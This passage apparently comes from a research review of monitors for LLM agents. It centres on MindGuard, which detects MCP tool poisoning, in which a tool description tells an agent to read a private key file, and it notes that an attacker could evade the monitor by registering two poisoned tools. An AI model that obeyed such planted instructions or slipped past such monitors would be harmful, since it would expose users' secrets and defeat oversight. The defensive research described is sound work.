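Security researchers can more easily determine why an agent misbehaved when they plant the cause themselves. In *MindGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to external tools. The attacker registers a tool whose description tells the agent to do something malicious, such as read a private key file before creating a folder. The agent follows the instruction using a legitimate tool, so the poisoned tool never runs and does not appear in the record of calls.

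MindGuard builds a graph whose nodes are the user's request, the available tools and the agent's call. Each edge's weight is the combined attention between the tokens of two nodes, after a filter has removed attention sinks. MindGuard then scores the graph with a measure of unusual influence to find a tool that received a lot of attention although the agent didn't call it. Unlike CHARM, it doesn't pass messages over the graph. It flagged poisoned calls with an average precision of 94% to 99% and identified the tool responsible in 95% to 100% of cases.

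Wang and colleagues say they use attention as a practical signal "without requiring perfect causal interpretability". Their test is still closer to a causal test than most, because they knew which tool contained the instruction that caused the bad call. But it covers only one kind of attack, and it doesn't show that high attention identifies the cause when an agent makes a mistake on its own.

*AttnTrace* (2025), which traces a language model's output to malicious text in its prompt, reports two problems with averaged attention. Much of the attention falls on tokens such as full stops, and when two malicious texts are both written to induce the same output, the model may split its attention between them, making each look less important. An attacker might be able to exploit this splitting against MindGuard by registering two poisoned tools.

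### Prototypes and access

The evidence for these monitors comes from research prototypes. Wang and colleagues describe MindGuard as a prototype. Developers tested G-Safeguard and XG-Guard on simulated groups of agents, AFANet and CHARM on benchmark data, and the assurance-case classifiers on a small collection of documents. High scores in these tests are a reason to try the monitors in practice, but they don't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms in a company's own systems or whether staff would understand the reasons given.

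The monitors also differ in who could use them. CHARM and MindGuard need the language model's attention weights, which users of a commercial model usually can't see. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) raises this objection to MindGuard and proposes a detector that uses only the tool calls and their content. Wang and colleagues expect the main users to be companies that run their own models. Monitors such as G-Safeguard and XG-Guard need only the agents' messages, so an outside auditor with records of those messages and a copy of the monitor could rerun it.
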